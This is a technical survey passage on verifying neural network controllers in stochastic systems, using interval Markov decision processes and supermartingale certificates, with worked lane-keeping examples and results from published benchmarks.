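In an interval Markov decision process, a designer can choose the actions if the controller doesn't exist yet. If the neural controller is already fixed, the designer has nothing to choose, but actions can still represent nondeterminism, such as whether the next control step misses its deadline. The analysis then assumes the worst action.

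### The adversary's recursion

With several cells, a tool calculates the bound backwards in time. At each step, an adversary picks the transition probabilities that make survival least likely. Let L(k, c) be the resulting probability of staying safe until step H for a model in cell c at step k. L(k, c) is always 0 for the unsafe state, and L(H, c) is 1 for every safe cell. For earlier steps,

L(k, c) = min over p of Σ p(c′) L(k+1, c′),

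where the sum runs over all cells c′. The adversary may choose any p whose values lie within the limits for c and add up to 1.

To find this minimum, the tool first gives every cell its lower probability limit. It then assigns the remaining probability to cells in increasing order of L, filling each to its upper limit before moving to the next.

To prove that L is a lower bound, let R(k, x) be the true probability that the loop stays safe from step k to step H if it is in state x at step k. The claim is that L(k, c) ≤ R(k, x) for every x in c. At step H, both sides are 1 for every safe cell, and for the unsafe state both are 0 at every step. Now suppose the claim holds at step k+1, and take any x in a safe cell c:

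- R(k, x) is the average of R(k+1, x′) over the next state x′. By assumption, R(k+1, x′) is at least L(k+1, c′) whenever x′ lands in c′.
- So R(k, x) ≥ Σ P(x, c′) L(k+1, c′).
- The true probabilities P(x, c′) lie within the limits and add up to 1, so the adversary could have chosen them. Since the adversary chose the minimum, the sum is at least L(k, c).

The claim therefore holds at step k, and by induction at every earlier step. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound in the same way. Riccardi and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers reach-avoid properties over an unbounded horizon.

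As the proof also shows, the bound is conservative because the adversary can act as if the vehicle were at the worst place in its cell at every step, while the true probabilities come from one state x. In the one-cell model, the vehicle therefore starts every step from the edge of the lane, although a real vehicle is usually near the centre.

### Splitting the lane

Smaller cells give the adversary less room. As in the previous section, the model only has to track the vehicle's distance from the centre. Let the inner cell contain distances up to 0.5 and the outer cell those from 0.5 to 1. The limits are then:

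| From | To inner cell | To outer cell | To unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cell | 0.886 to 0.904 | 0.095 to 0.112 | 0.0009 to 0.0015 |
| Outer cell | 0.832 to 0.886 | 0.112 to 0.165 | 0.0015 to 0.0039 |

From the outer cell, the three lower limits add up to 0.9455, which leaves a probability of 0.0545 to assign. The adversary raises the unsafe state to its upper limit, which uses 0.0024, and assigns the other 0.0521 to the outer cell. This matches how a vehicle at the edge of the lane behaves. But the model reaches the outer cell in only about one step in nine, so the high risk of 0.0039 no longer applies at every step.

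The next table shows the bounds on surviving 100 steps from the centre, with cells of equal width.

| Cells | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

One split removes more than two thirds of the gap between the bounds. Ten cells are enough to prove a survival probability of 0.89, whereas cutting off the noise at 0.8 proved only 0.46.

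This works so well partly because the noise is large compared with the cells. Positions in the inner cell differ by up to 0.5, but the controller shrinks this difference to 0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 then blurs it further. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the chance of moving from the inner cell to within 0.05 of the centre would be almost 1 from the centre and almost 0 from a distance of 0.5, so the interval would be too wide to be of much use. This method therefore needs small cells when the noise is small, which is when the cutoff method from the section on reachable sets works best.

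### Policies that choose at random

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced IMDPs for verifying neural policies that choose actions at random, using probabilities output by the network, such as 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. In their model the plant has no noise, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Their earlier work used ordinary Markov decision processes, which give each transition a single probability. A single probability is too restrictive here because a network can assign very different probabilities to an action in different parts of a cell.

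The last layer of such a network produces one score per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An action's probability is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. A mixed-integer linear program cannot express softmax, so Bacci and Parker bound the scores instead, by solving two optimisation problems per action. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. If one action's score lies between 1 and 2 and the other's between 0 and 0.5, the first action has a probability between 0.62 and 0.88.

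If these intervals are too wide, the tool splits the cell. It samples 1000 points in the cell to find where the policy's probabilities change, and cuts there. Sampling can only underestimate the spread of these probabilities, so the tool stops splitting only after the optimiser confirms that the spread is below a chosen threshold.

The tool starts from the initial states and adds the sets that the loop can reach, step by step, instead of covering the whole state space with a fixed grid. To keep the model small, it can merge a new set into an earlier one that contains it. The table gives upper bounds on the probability of failure for policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 ReLU units.

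| Benchmark | Steps | Shape of sets | Merging | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

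In the first benchmark, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. The three rows are for the larger of two sets of starting states. All three bounds are sound, so the true failure probability is 0, and the bound of 0.63 is due entirely to imprecision in the analysis. For cruise control, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings.

The horizons are short, typically the longest that the tool could handle within three hours. For a controller that acts ten times a second, seven steps cover less than a second of driving. Most of the running time went into building the model rather than solving it.

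The printed proof of soundness has a gap. It lets the adversary choose the upper limit of every interval at once, which usually isn't permitted because the limits add up to more than 1. The theorem is still true, because the adversary can choose the policy's actual probabilities in the concrete state, as in the induction above.

### When the plant model is a network too

Engineers sometimes have no equations for the plant and instead train a network on recorded data to predict its next state. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) builds IMDPs for such models, with the next state given by the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise. A separate network describes the plant's behaviour under each available action, and an action can stand for a feedback controller, including a neural one. In that case, the method chooses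 when to switch between controllers.

For each cell, the tool computes linear bounds on the network's prediction, using the LiRPA methods described earlier, and encloses the predictions in a box. It also changes coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction. The probability of landing in a target cell is then a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, and its extremes are easy to locate:

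- The probability is highest when the prediction is as close as possible to the centre of the target cell in every direction.
- It is lowest when the prediction is as far from that centre as possible.

The tool therefore evaluates a formula twice for each pair of cells instead of solving two optimisation problems. The box makes the limits looser, so the tool computes the lower limit from a tighter shape for targets that overlap the box.

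The method starts with large cells and splits those that contribute most to the uncertainty. It ranks cells by the gap between their upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, multiplied by the total width of the probability intervals on transitions into them. It splits each selected cell along the direction that the network stretches most.

Adams and colleagues tested this on three systems. In the first, a car with three state variables had to pass an obstacle and reach a target area, with seven controllers to choose from. The analysis took 36 minutes and produced about 10,000 cells, roughly a fifth as many as a uniform grid of the smallest cells would need. Most of the small cells were in critical places, such as around the corners of the obstacle. The analysis of a system with two variables took 65 seconds and produced 1,500 cells.

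The largest system had five variables and networks with five hidden layers of 100 units. The analysis took two hours and used about 15,000 cells. For a large part of the state space, the tool showed that the loop either almost always or almost never succeeds.

These guarantees hold for the trained network with its assumed noise distribution. They hold for the physical plant only if the network's prediction errors follow that distribution, which can't be established from the IMDP.

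### Distributions that no state can produce

In the lane-keeping example, the adversary's worst choice matches the behaviour of a real vehicle at the outer edge of its cell. In general, the adversary can combine limits from different states, and the resulting distribution may not match any state.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) illustrates this with a small linear system. The noise is divided into five ranges, each with probability 0.2. From a given cell, noise in the first range takes the system to cell 1 or 2, noise in the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. The transition probability is therefore between 0 and 0.2 for cells 1 and 6, and between 0 and 0.4 for each of the other four.

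An IMDP stores only these limits, so the adversary may give cell 1 a probability of 0.2 and cells 2 and 3 a probability of 0.4 each. But noise in the fifth range always leads to cell 5 or 6, so those two cells must have a combined probability of at least 0.2. If the chances of survival from the six cells are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the IMDP's bound is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.62.

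A set-valued model fixes this. The noise falls in each range with its known probability, and the adversary chooses only among the cells reachable under that range. In the example, the adversary takes the lower-numbered cell each time, and the bound rises to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.70. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise ranges, this model never gives a looser bound than an IMDP. They also tightened the IMDP's bound by adding intervals for groups of cells, but the set-valued model is always at least as tight, and solving it doesn't require a linear program at every step.

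The next table compares the two models. The bound is the guaranteed probability of success, averaged over 100 randomly chosen starting cells, and the time covers solving the model but not building it.

| System | Cells | IMDP bound | Set-valued bound | IMDP minutes | Set-valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 901 | 0.645 | 0.923 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 5626 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 16.9 | 4.5 |
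| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.479 | 0.707 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| Heating, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

In simulation, the two-variable unicycle and the heating system succeeded almost every time, so most of the IMDP's shortfall came from the model. The three-variable unicycle succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, and even the better bound is well below that.

None of these systems contains a neural network, but the method should also work for neural loops. It only requires the set of cells that the loop can reach from a given cell under a given range of noise, and the tools that bound a network and plant together can provide this.

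### Leaving the controller some freedom

A guarantee from an IMDP normally covers one controller, and any later change to that controller voids it. Riccardi and colleagues instead certify a set of permitted commands for each cell. They compute the probability limits over all states in the cell and all permitted commands, so the bound holds whichever permitted command the controller picks. While the system runs, an optimiser picks the one that best serves a second goal, such as saving energy.

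One test used a model with 50,400 cells to represent a weak car that has to climb out of a valley. With a single command per cell, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.991. Allowing each command to vary by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, reduced it to 0.987 but cut the average cost by 53 per cent. Allowing commands to vary by 0.2 reduced it to 0.744 without lowering the cost further.

A simulated car that steers around obstacles gained much less. Its control cost fell by 2 per cent, while the guarantee fell from 0.997 to 0.992. With slightly larger sets of commands, the guarantee fell to 0.121. On a laptop, the optimiser needed about 5 seconds per step for this car and 7 for the other, far too slow for a vehicle that needs a new command every tenth of a second.

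The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted commands, so a neural network could replace the optimiser. A network verifier would have to check that the network's output stays within the permitted set on every cell. After retraining, the engineer could keep the IMDP and repeat only this check.

Such freedom weakens the guarantee for the lane-keeping loop. If every command within 0.1 of −x is permitted, the worst choice has the same effect as an adversary who pushes the vehicle by 0.1 towards the nearer edge. Even with very small cells, the guarantee then can't exceed 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the original network.

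### How the number of cells grows

Grids become impractical as the number of state variables increases. The heating benchmark divides each room's temperature range into 12 intervals, which gives 144 cells for two rooms, 1728 for three and 20,736 for four, plus the unsafe state. Six rooms would need almost three million cells. The table of limits grows even faster, because Gaussian noise can move the system from any cell to any other, so every pair of cells needs an entry. The 12-variable quadrotor that CORA verified with reachable sets would need a trillion cells at ten intervals per variable.

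Researchers have found several ways to reduce the number of cells:

- Adams and colleagues split only the cells that matter. Their 15,000 cells for five variables would give a uniform grid fewer than seven intervals per variable.
- Bacci and Parker build only the part of the model that the loop can reach, with shapes that fit the policy better than rectangles do. For cruise control without merging, octagons needed about 30 per cent fewer states than rectangles and gave a slightly better bound.
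- Gracia and Lahijanian get more out of each cell. For the two-variable unicycle, their model with 2026 cells had a smaller average gap between its bounds than the IMDP with 5626 cells, 0.033 against 0.048.

Each of these helps by a constant factor, or by more when only a small part of the state space matters, but none removes the worst-case exponential growth. Merging states is riskier. In the bouncing-ball benchmark, it reduced the number of rectangles from 18,890 to 1,727 but raised the failure bound from 0.006 to 0.63.

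### Running the policy on a model that is already finite

If the plant model has finitely many states from the start, a tool doesn't need to bound the network. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, run the policy in every state it can reach and record the probability of each action. To get the probability of moving from one state to another, they multiply each action's probability by the chance that the action leads there, and add up the results. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

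The result is an ordinary Markov chain with no intervals. Storm, a program that checks finite probabilistic models, then calculates the probability of success or failure. The network's size and architecture affect only the running time, so the method works for large networks that a mixed-integer program couldn't handle. The method requires a policy with no memory.

Gross and Spieker applied the method to three simple games. In one, an agent crosses a road and reaches the other side with probability 0.7. The model has 496 states, and the analysis took 11 seconds. In another, an agent on a grid must avoid two moving obstacles, and it collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84. This model has 15,625 states, and the analysis took 22 minutes, almost all of it spent building the model.

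The third game, in which a climber has to avoid falling objects, shows why the analysis has to include the policy's random choices. The tool computes a collision probability of 0 if it considers only the most likely action in each state, but 1 if it considers all the actions. Over an unbounded horizon, even a small persistent risk makes a collision certain, so a probability of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the policy plays badly.

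The results are exact for the finite model but don't automatically apply to a continuous plant. If an engineer replaced the lane with a row of points and ran the network only at those points, Storm's result could be too high, as with the single-point model in the previous section.

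## Certificates that bound the probability of failure

A supermartingale certificate replaces the large transition table of an interval Markov decision process with a single function V. V gives every state a number that is low where the loop starts and high in unsafe states. If this number hardly rises on average from one step to the next, it is unlikely to reach the high values of unsafe states, so the loop is unlikely to fail.

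### The basic bound

A supermartingale is a sequence of random numbers in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than the current value. A gambler's money is an example if every bet is fair or favours the casino.

To bound the probability of failure, V must meet three conditions:

- V(x) is at least 0 in every state.
- V(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) + c, for some constant c ≥ 0.

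The probability of failure within H steps is then at most V(x(0)) + cH.

To prove this, suppose the state stops changing as soon as the loop enters an unsafe state, and let M(k) = V(x(k)) + c(H − k). Until then, V rises by at most c per step on average, while the second term falls by exactly c. Afterwards, V stays the same and the second term keeps falling. M is therefore a supermartingale, and the expected value of M(H) is at most M(0), which is V(x(0)) + cH. M(H) equals V(x(H)), which is at least 1 if the loop has failed and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure. That probability is therefore at most V(x(0)) + cH.

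For the lane-keeping loop with Gaussian noise, one possible certificate is V(x) = cosh(10x)/cosh(10), where cosh(z) is the average of e^z and e^−z. This function is almost 0 at the centre of the lane, 1 at the edge and higher outside. The expected value of cosh(10(0.2x + w)) is e^4.5 cosh(2x), so the expected increase in one step is

[e^4.5 cosh(2x) − cosh(10x)] / cosh(10).

The largest value is c = 0.0088, at a distance of about 0.32 from the centre. A vehicle that starts at the centre therefore leaves the lane within ten steps with probability at most 0.09. The true probability is about 0.011.

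The bound is loose because of the choice of V. Replacing the 10 with another number hardly tightens it, but other functions give much tighter bounds. Both alternatives in the table equal 1 outside the lane.

| V inside the lane | c | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosh(10x)/cosh(10) | 0.0088 | 0.088 | 0.88 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.0039 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| Risk of leaving in the next step, minus that risk at the centre | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
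| True failure probability | – | 0.011 | 0.103 |

The cosh function overstates the danger near the edge. Its value at 0.8 is 0.135, although the controller almost always brings the vehicle back from there. The best certificate is the true failure probability at each state and step, which the recursion in the first section computes. Its expected value stays constant until the loop stops, so c is 0 and the bound is exact.

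A good certificate therefore resembles the failure probability, which is usually unknown when the plant has several variables and a neural controller. Older methods search for V among polynomials. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) points out that these methods require polynomial dynamics and scale poorly with the number of variables. The methods it surveys train a second neural network to serve as V instead.

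### Reaching a goal without failing

Over an unbounded horizon, the term cH grows without limit unless c is 0. For the Gaussian lane-keeping loop, no V with c = 0 gives a useful bound, because the vehicle eventually leaves the lane with probability 1. Reach-avoid properties are easier to prove over an unbounded horizon because the loop only has to stay safe until it reaches its target.

For these properties, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduce the reach-avoid supermartingale. If p is the required probability of success, V must be continuous and meet four conditions:

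1. **Nonnegativity.** V is at least 0 everywhere.
2. **Initial condition.** V is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. **Safety condition.** V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. **Expected decrease.** Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

In the lane-keeping loop, suppose the vehicle starts within 0.9 of the centre, the target is |x| ≤ 0.3 and p is 0.99. The following V works:

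- It is 0 up to a distance of 0.29 from the centre, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.3.
- It stays at 1 up to a distance of 0.9, then rises in a straight line to 100 at the edge of the lane.
- It stays at 100 outside the lane.

From a distance of 0.9, where V is 1, the expected next value of V is about 0.94. It is lower from states nearer the centre but outside the target. Between 0.9 and the edge, V rises far faster than its expected next value. The probability that the vehicle reaches the target without leaving the lane is therefore at least 0.99, and the true probability from 0.9 is about 0.996.

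The general proof uses a maximal inequality: a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less ever reaches a level λ with probability at most 1/λ. The loop can enter an unsafe state only if V reaches λ = 1/(1 − p), which happens with probability at most 1 − p. The fixed decrease ε ensures that, with probability 1, either the loop reaches the target or V reaches λ. Since V cannot fall below 0, the expected number of steps before this happens is at most V(x(0))/ε.

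Two older kinds of certificate each cover half of this property. A stochastic barrier function only bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state, because it has no target and allows ε = 0. A ranking supermartingale proves that the loop reaches the target with probability 1, but it has no unsafe set. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) used ranking supermartingales to prove that neural controllers stabilise a plant and to bound how long this takes.

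### Training a certificate and checking it

Žikelić and colleagues find V by alternating between a learner and a verifier. They first train the controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the target and penalising it for entering an unsafe state. The learner then trains V on sample states, penalising every violation of the conditions, and can adjust the controller at the same time. When a check fails at some states, the verifier adds them to the training samples and refines its grid.

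A final layer whose output is always positive guarantees that the certificate V is nonnegative. The verifier checks the initial and safety conditions by computing interval bounds on V over each grid cell. The expected-decrease condition is harder to check, partly because there is no general formula for the average output of a neural network over random inputs. The verifier therefore divides the range of noise values into cells, multiplies an upper bound on V for each cell by the cell's probability, and adds up the results.

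A tight bound requires small noise cells. In the lane-keeping certificate just described, V is 1 at a distance of 0.9, and its true expected value after the next step is 0.94. If each noise cell covers 0.1 of the vehicle's next position, the upper bound on that expected value is 1.4, so the check fails. With cells of 0.01, the bound is 0.98 and the check passes.

The condition must also hold at infinitely many states, and the verifier can test only finitely many. It extends each test to nearby states with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how much its output can change per unit change in its input. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the plant and the controller. At every relevant grid point, the verifier requires

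expected next value of V < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

The margin τK covers the states between grid points. In the lane-keeping example, V rises by 99 over a distance of 0.1, so L_V is 990. With L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 1, K is about 3400. The smallest decrease is about 0.06, so a uniform grid needs almost 60,000 points for a plant with one state variable. As with intervals, some precision is lost because the formula ignores how the controller reacts. It allows the next position to change by 2.4 per unit change in x, whereas in the closed loop it changes by 0.2.

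Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with limited control, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task. Controllers and certificates each had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and the time limit was three hours. The table gives the highest success probability proved over an unbounded horizon.

| Task | Ranking certificate, safety bound added afterwards | Reach-avoid certificate | Poor controller, fixed | Poor controller, retrained with V |
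|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.834 | 0.933 | failed | 0.967 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.479 | 0.921 | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 0.904 | failed | 0.809 |

The "poor" controllers had 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100. The loop repaired two of the three, but the proof then applies to the retrained controller, not the original. For the linear system, the repaired controller got a better bound than the one with more initial training, so the results depend partly on how the joint training happens to go. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the cause may be the controller, the certificate or the grid. A proved success rate of 0.90 still allows one run in ten to fail.

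### Logarithmic certificates

Proving a higher success probability requires a steeper certificate. V must rise from at most 1 at the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe states. If these are 0.1 apart, as in the lane-keeping example, L_V must be at least 990 for p = 0.99 and about 10 million for p = 0.999999. The grid must become finer in proportion.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The new V must be at most 0 in the initial states and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) in the unsafe states. The expected-decrease condition becomes

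ln E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where E stands for the expected value. If V meets these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale. The minimum slopes in the lane-keeping example drop to 46 for p = 0.99 and 138 for p = 0.999999.

The gain also depends on how the verifier handles the states between grid points. If V changes by at most τK between a grid point and its neighbours, exp(V) changes by at most a factor of e^(τK), so the safety margin is proportional to the certificate's value. In an example with p = 0.9999, Badings and colleagues consider a grid point where exp(V) is 148. A check based on the global Lipschitz constant of exp(V) subtracts 200, which leaves −52. This check cannot pass, because the expected value would have to be below −52 and it is always positive. The logarithmic check reduces 148 only to 145.5. The subtractive check would need a grid more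 than 60 times finer in every dimension to match this.

Taking logarithms makes the new condition harder to meet than an ordinary decrease in V, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the average of the exponents. (The paper states this comparison backwards.) In practice, the benefit of smaller slopes outweighs this added difficulty.

Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies together the largest possible amplification of each layer, even when the unit with the strongest input has little influence on the next layer. For a small network with two inputs and two ReLU units, this bound is 10. Weighting each unit by its influence reduces it to 6. Also writing ReLU(z) as the average of z and |z| reduces it to 4, the exact value.

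Finally, they refine the grid only where a check fails and a finer grid could help. If V violates a condition at the grid point itself, refinement can't fix the violation, so they send the point back to the learner.

With these changes, they consistently proved success probabilities as high as 0.999999. The method assumes bounded noise. Truncating Gaussian noise at five standard deviations to meet this assumption would use up more than half of the permitted failure probability in a single step, because a draw falls outside that range with probability 0.0000006.

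### Certificates in continuous time

A certificate for a sampled loop does not cover what happens between samples, so it could miss the pothole in the earlier example. A continuous-time model describes the state by a stochastic differential equation:

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW.

Here f is the drift, meaning the average direction and speed of motion, and g is the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time t is Gaussian with variance t.

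The expected change per step becomes an expected rate of change, which the generator G gives. With one state variable,

GV = f V′ + ½ g² V″.

The second derivative appears because noise pushes the state equally in both directions. Where V curves upwards, a push that increases V adds more than the opposite push removes, so noise raises V on average. If V is at most 1 in the initial states and at least β in unsafe states, and GV is negative everywhere outside the target and the unsafe set, the loop succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

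ReLU networks don't meet this condition. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is 0 almost everywhere and does not exist at the kinks. For example, V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. If the state follows pure Brownian motion, GV is 0 everywhere except at the kink at 0, so a check that skipped the kink would wrongly show that V never rises on average. Starting from 0, the average of |x| after time t is about 0.8√t, and the kink causes all of this growth. Certificate networks for continuous time therefore use smooth units, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

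In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) built the first neural certificates of this kind with formal guarantees. Their tool trains V on sample states, then divides the state space into cells, computes interval bounds on V and GV, and splits the cells where the bounds are too loose. It handled two systems with two state variables each, including an inverted pendulum with a neural controller. On average, each check of the pendulum took 15 seconds, and training needed about three checks.

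*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines training and checking. The loss is the total violation of the conditions, computed from bounds that hold over whole cells, so when it reaches zero the certificate is valid without a further check. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions comfortably. The controller can be a ReLU network because only the certificate must be smooth.

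The next table compares the two methods for a success probability of 0.95. All the systems except the pendulum are geometric Brownian motions, whose noise grows with the state.

| System | Neustroev and colleagues, time | Cells | Kong and colleagues, time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 129 seconds | 49,306 | 423 seconds | 9,227 |
| Geometric, 2 variables | 54 seconds | 92,911 | 14 seconds | 607 |
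| Geometric, 3 variables | out of memory | 434,186 | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| Geometric, 4 variables | not run | – | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| Geometric, 5 variables | not run | – | 32 hours | 342,208 |

Certificates avoid the transition table of a finite model, but they still need a grid, and the number of cells grows steeply with each added variable. Kong and colleagues use samples to justify a variant that handles ten variables in under two minutes, but it gives a weaker kind of guarantee, explained in the next section.

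Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together. In the hardest case, a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables had to change from near-hover to forward flight. After 23 hours of training, the guaranteed success probability was 0.95, and every simulated flight succeeded. Like the model in the study of the taxiing aircraft, these models idealise the controller as acting continuously.

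### Which properties have a certificate

A property can hold even when no certificate of a given kind can prove it. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin, and can borrow from the casino after running out of money. The gambler falls into debt with probability 1, but the expected time to do so is infinite. No ranking supermartingale with a fixed decrease ε can prove that the gambler eventually falls into debt, because it would imply a finite expected time of at most V(x(0))/ε.

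A proof rule is complete if every system with the property has a certificate. Abate and Ichtchenko study completeness for omega-regular properties, a large class of requirements on infinite runs that finite automata can express. An example is "if the battery runs low infinitely often, the robot recharges infinitely often". They show that proving such a property reduces to three simpler kinds of task:

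- proving that the loop reaches certain regions with probability 1,
- proving that it never leaves these regions,
- bounding the probability that the loop as a whole stays safe.

From this they obtain the first complete supermartingale certificates for omega-regular properties that hold with probability 1. If a property holds with a lower probability, their certificates can prove a bound as close to that probability as desired. The reduction works for any state space, but the complete certificates exist so far only for systems with countably many states, such as the gambler with whole dollars, and do not cover a vehicle whose position is a real number. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that a network can represent the certificate or that training will find it.

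Reinforcement learning may produce some certificates as a by-product. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ < 1 for every step of delay. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from 1/(1 − γ) gives a valid certificate for an omega-regular property.

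If a robot is k steps from a goal, moves one step closer each time, and receives a reward of 1 per step once there, its value is γ^k/(1 − γ). The certificate is then (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), which falls by γ^(k−1) on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the decrease is 1 at one step from the goal but only 0.00003 at 100 steps. The decrease therefore has a fixed minimum only if the expected time to the goal is bounded, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the property holds with probability 1, so the method doesn't bound a nonzero failure probability. The theorem covers continuous states, but Abate and colleagues tested it only on finite grid worlds, computing the value function by solving a system of equations. With a learned approximation of the value function, a verifier would still have to check the certificate's conditions.

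### Certificates for unknown parameters

Certificates can also cover parameters that are constant but unknown, such as the slope of a road. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) adds the parameters to the state and keeps them constant. In the lane-keeping loop with a constant push b between −0.1 and 0.1, the certificate becomes a function V(x, b) that must meet the conditions for every b. It can in principle prove a 100-step survival probability close to 0.80, the true worst case for a constant push, instead of the 0.77 for a push that an adversary can change.

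Their algorithms can also divide the possible parameter values into a region where a controller provably succeeds and one where every controller provably fails. In one example, a random walk has to get from about 2 to at least 90, and the controller can add at most 0.6 per step. If an unknown parameter subtracts 1 per step, the walk moves backwards on average whatever the controller does.

The method requires polynomial dynamics and searches for polynomial certificates with an SMT solver. The tests covered random walks but no neural controllers. Any controller the method designs may depend on the parameters, so a vehicle may need to measure the slope of the road.

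### A guarantee of certain safety that fails

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) makes a much stronger claim than a bound on the probability of failure. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and 0 on its boundary. Its theorem states that if Gh ≥ −h wherever h is positive, a loop that starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability 1.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this with standard Brownian motion. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The condition Gh ≥ −h holds throughout the safe set because there is no drift and h has no curvature, which makes Gh equal to 0. But a path that starts at 1 falls below 0 within one unit of time with probability 0.32, within 100 units with probability 0.92, and eventually with probability 1.

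The original proof divides time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level. It shows by induction that a lower bound on h holds in every interval between crossings, then wrongly assumes that these intervals cover all time. Infinitely many intervals can add up to a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. For Brownian motion, So and colleagues prove that all the crossing times in the proof after the initial time coincide, because once the path touches the level, it crosses it infinitely often in an arbitrarily short time. The intervals after the first crossing therefore have length zero, so the induction doesn't cover any later time.

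The same condition does support a weaker claim. If h never exceeds M in the safe set, e^t h(x(t)) does not fall on average before the loop fails. At time T, it is at most e^T M if the loop has survived and counts as 0 if the loop has failed. The probability of survival to time T is therefore at least e^(−T) h(x(0))/M, which shrinks towards 0 as T grows.

To guarantee safety with probability 1, the controller must push back harder and harder as the state nears the boundary. A reciprocal barrier function, which grows to infinity at the boundary, does give this guarantee, as So and colleagues prove. They also show that, with noise of strength 1, a drift of 1/(2h) away from the boundary, where h is the distance to it, is enough to keep the state from ever reaching it, but a drift of 1/√h is not, although it too grows without limit. The sufficient drift is 50 at h = 0.01 and 5000 at h = 0.0001.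 *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise finds that reciprocal barrier functions need unbounded control at the boundary.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, give conditions for safety with probability 1 and also propose a barrier function that bounds the probability of staying safe. Because real actuators have limited force, such a bound is a more realistic goal than safety with probability 1, including when barrier functions correct a controller's commands at run time.

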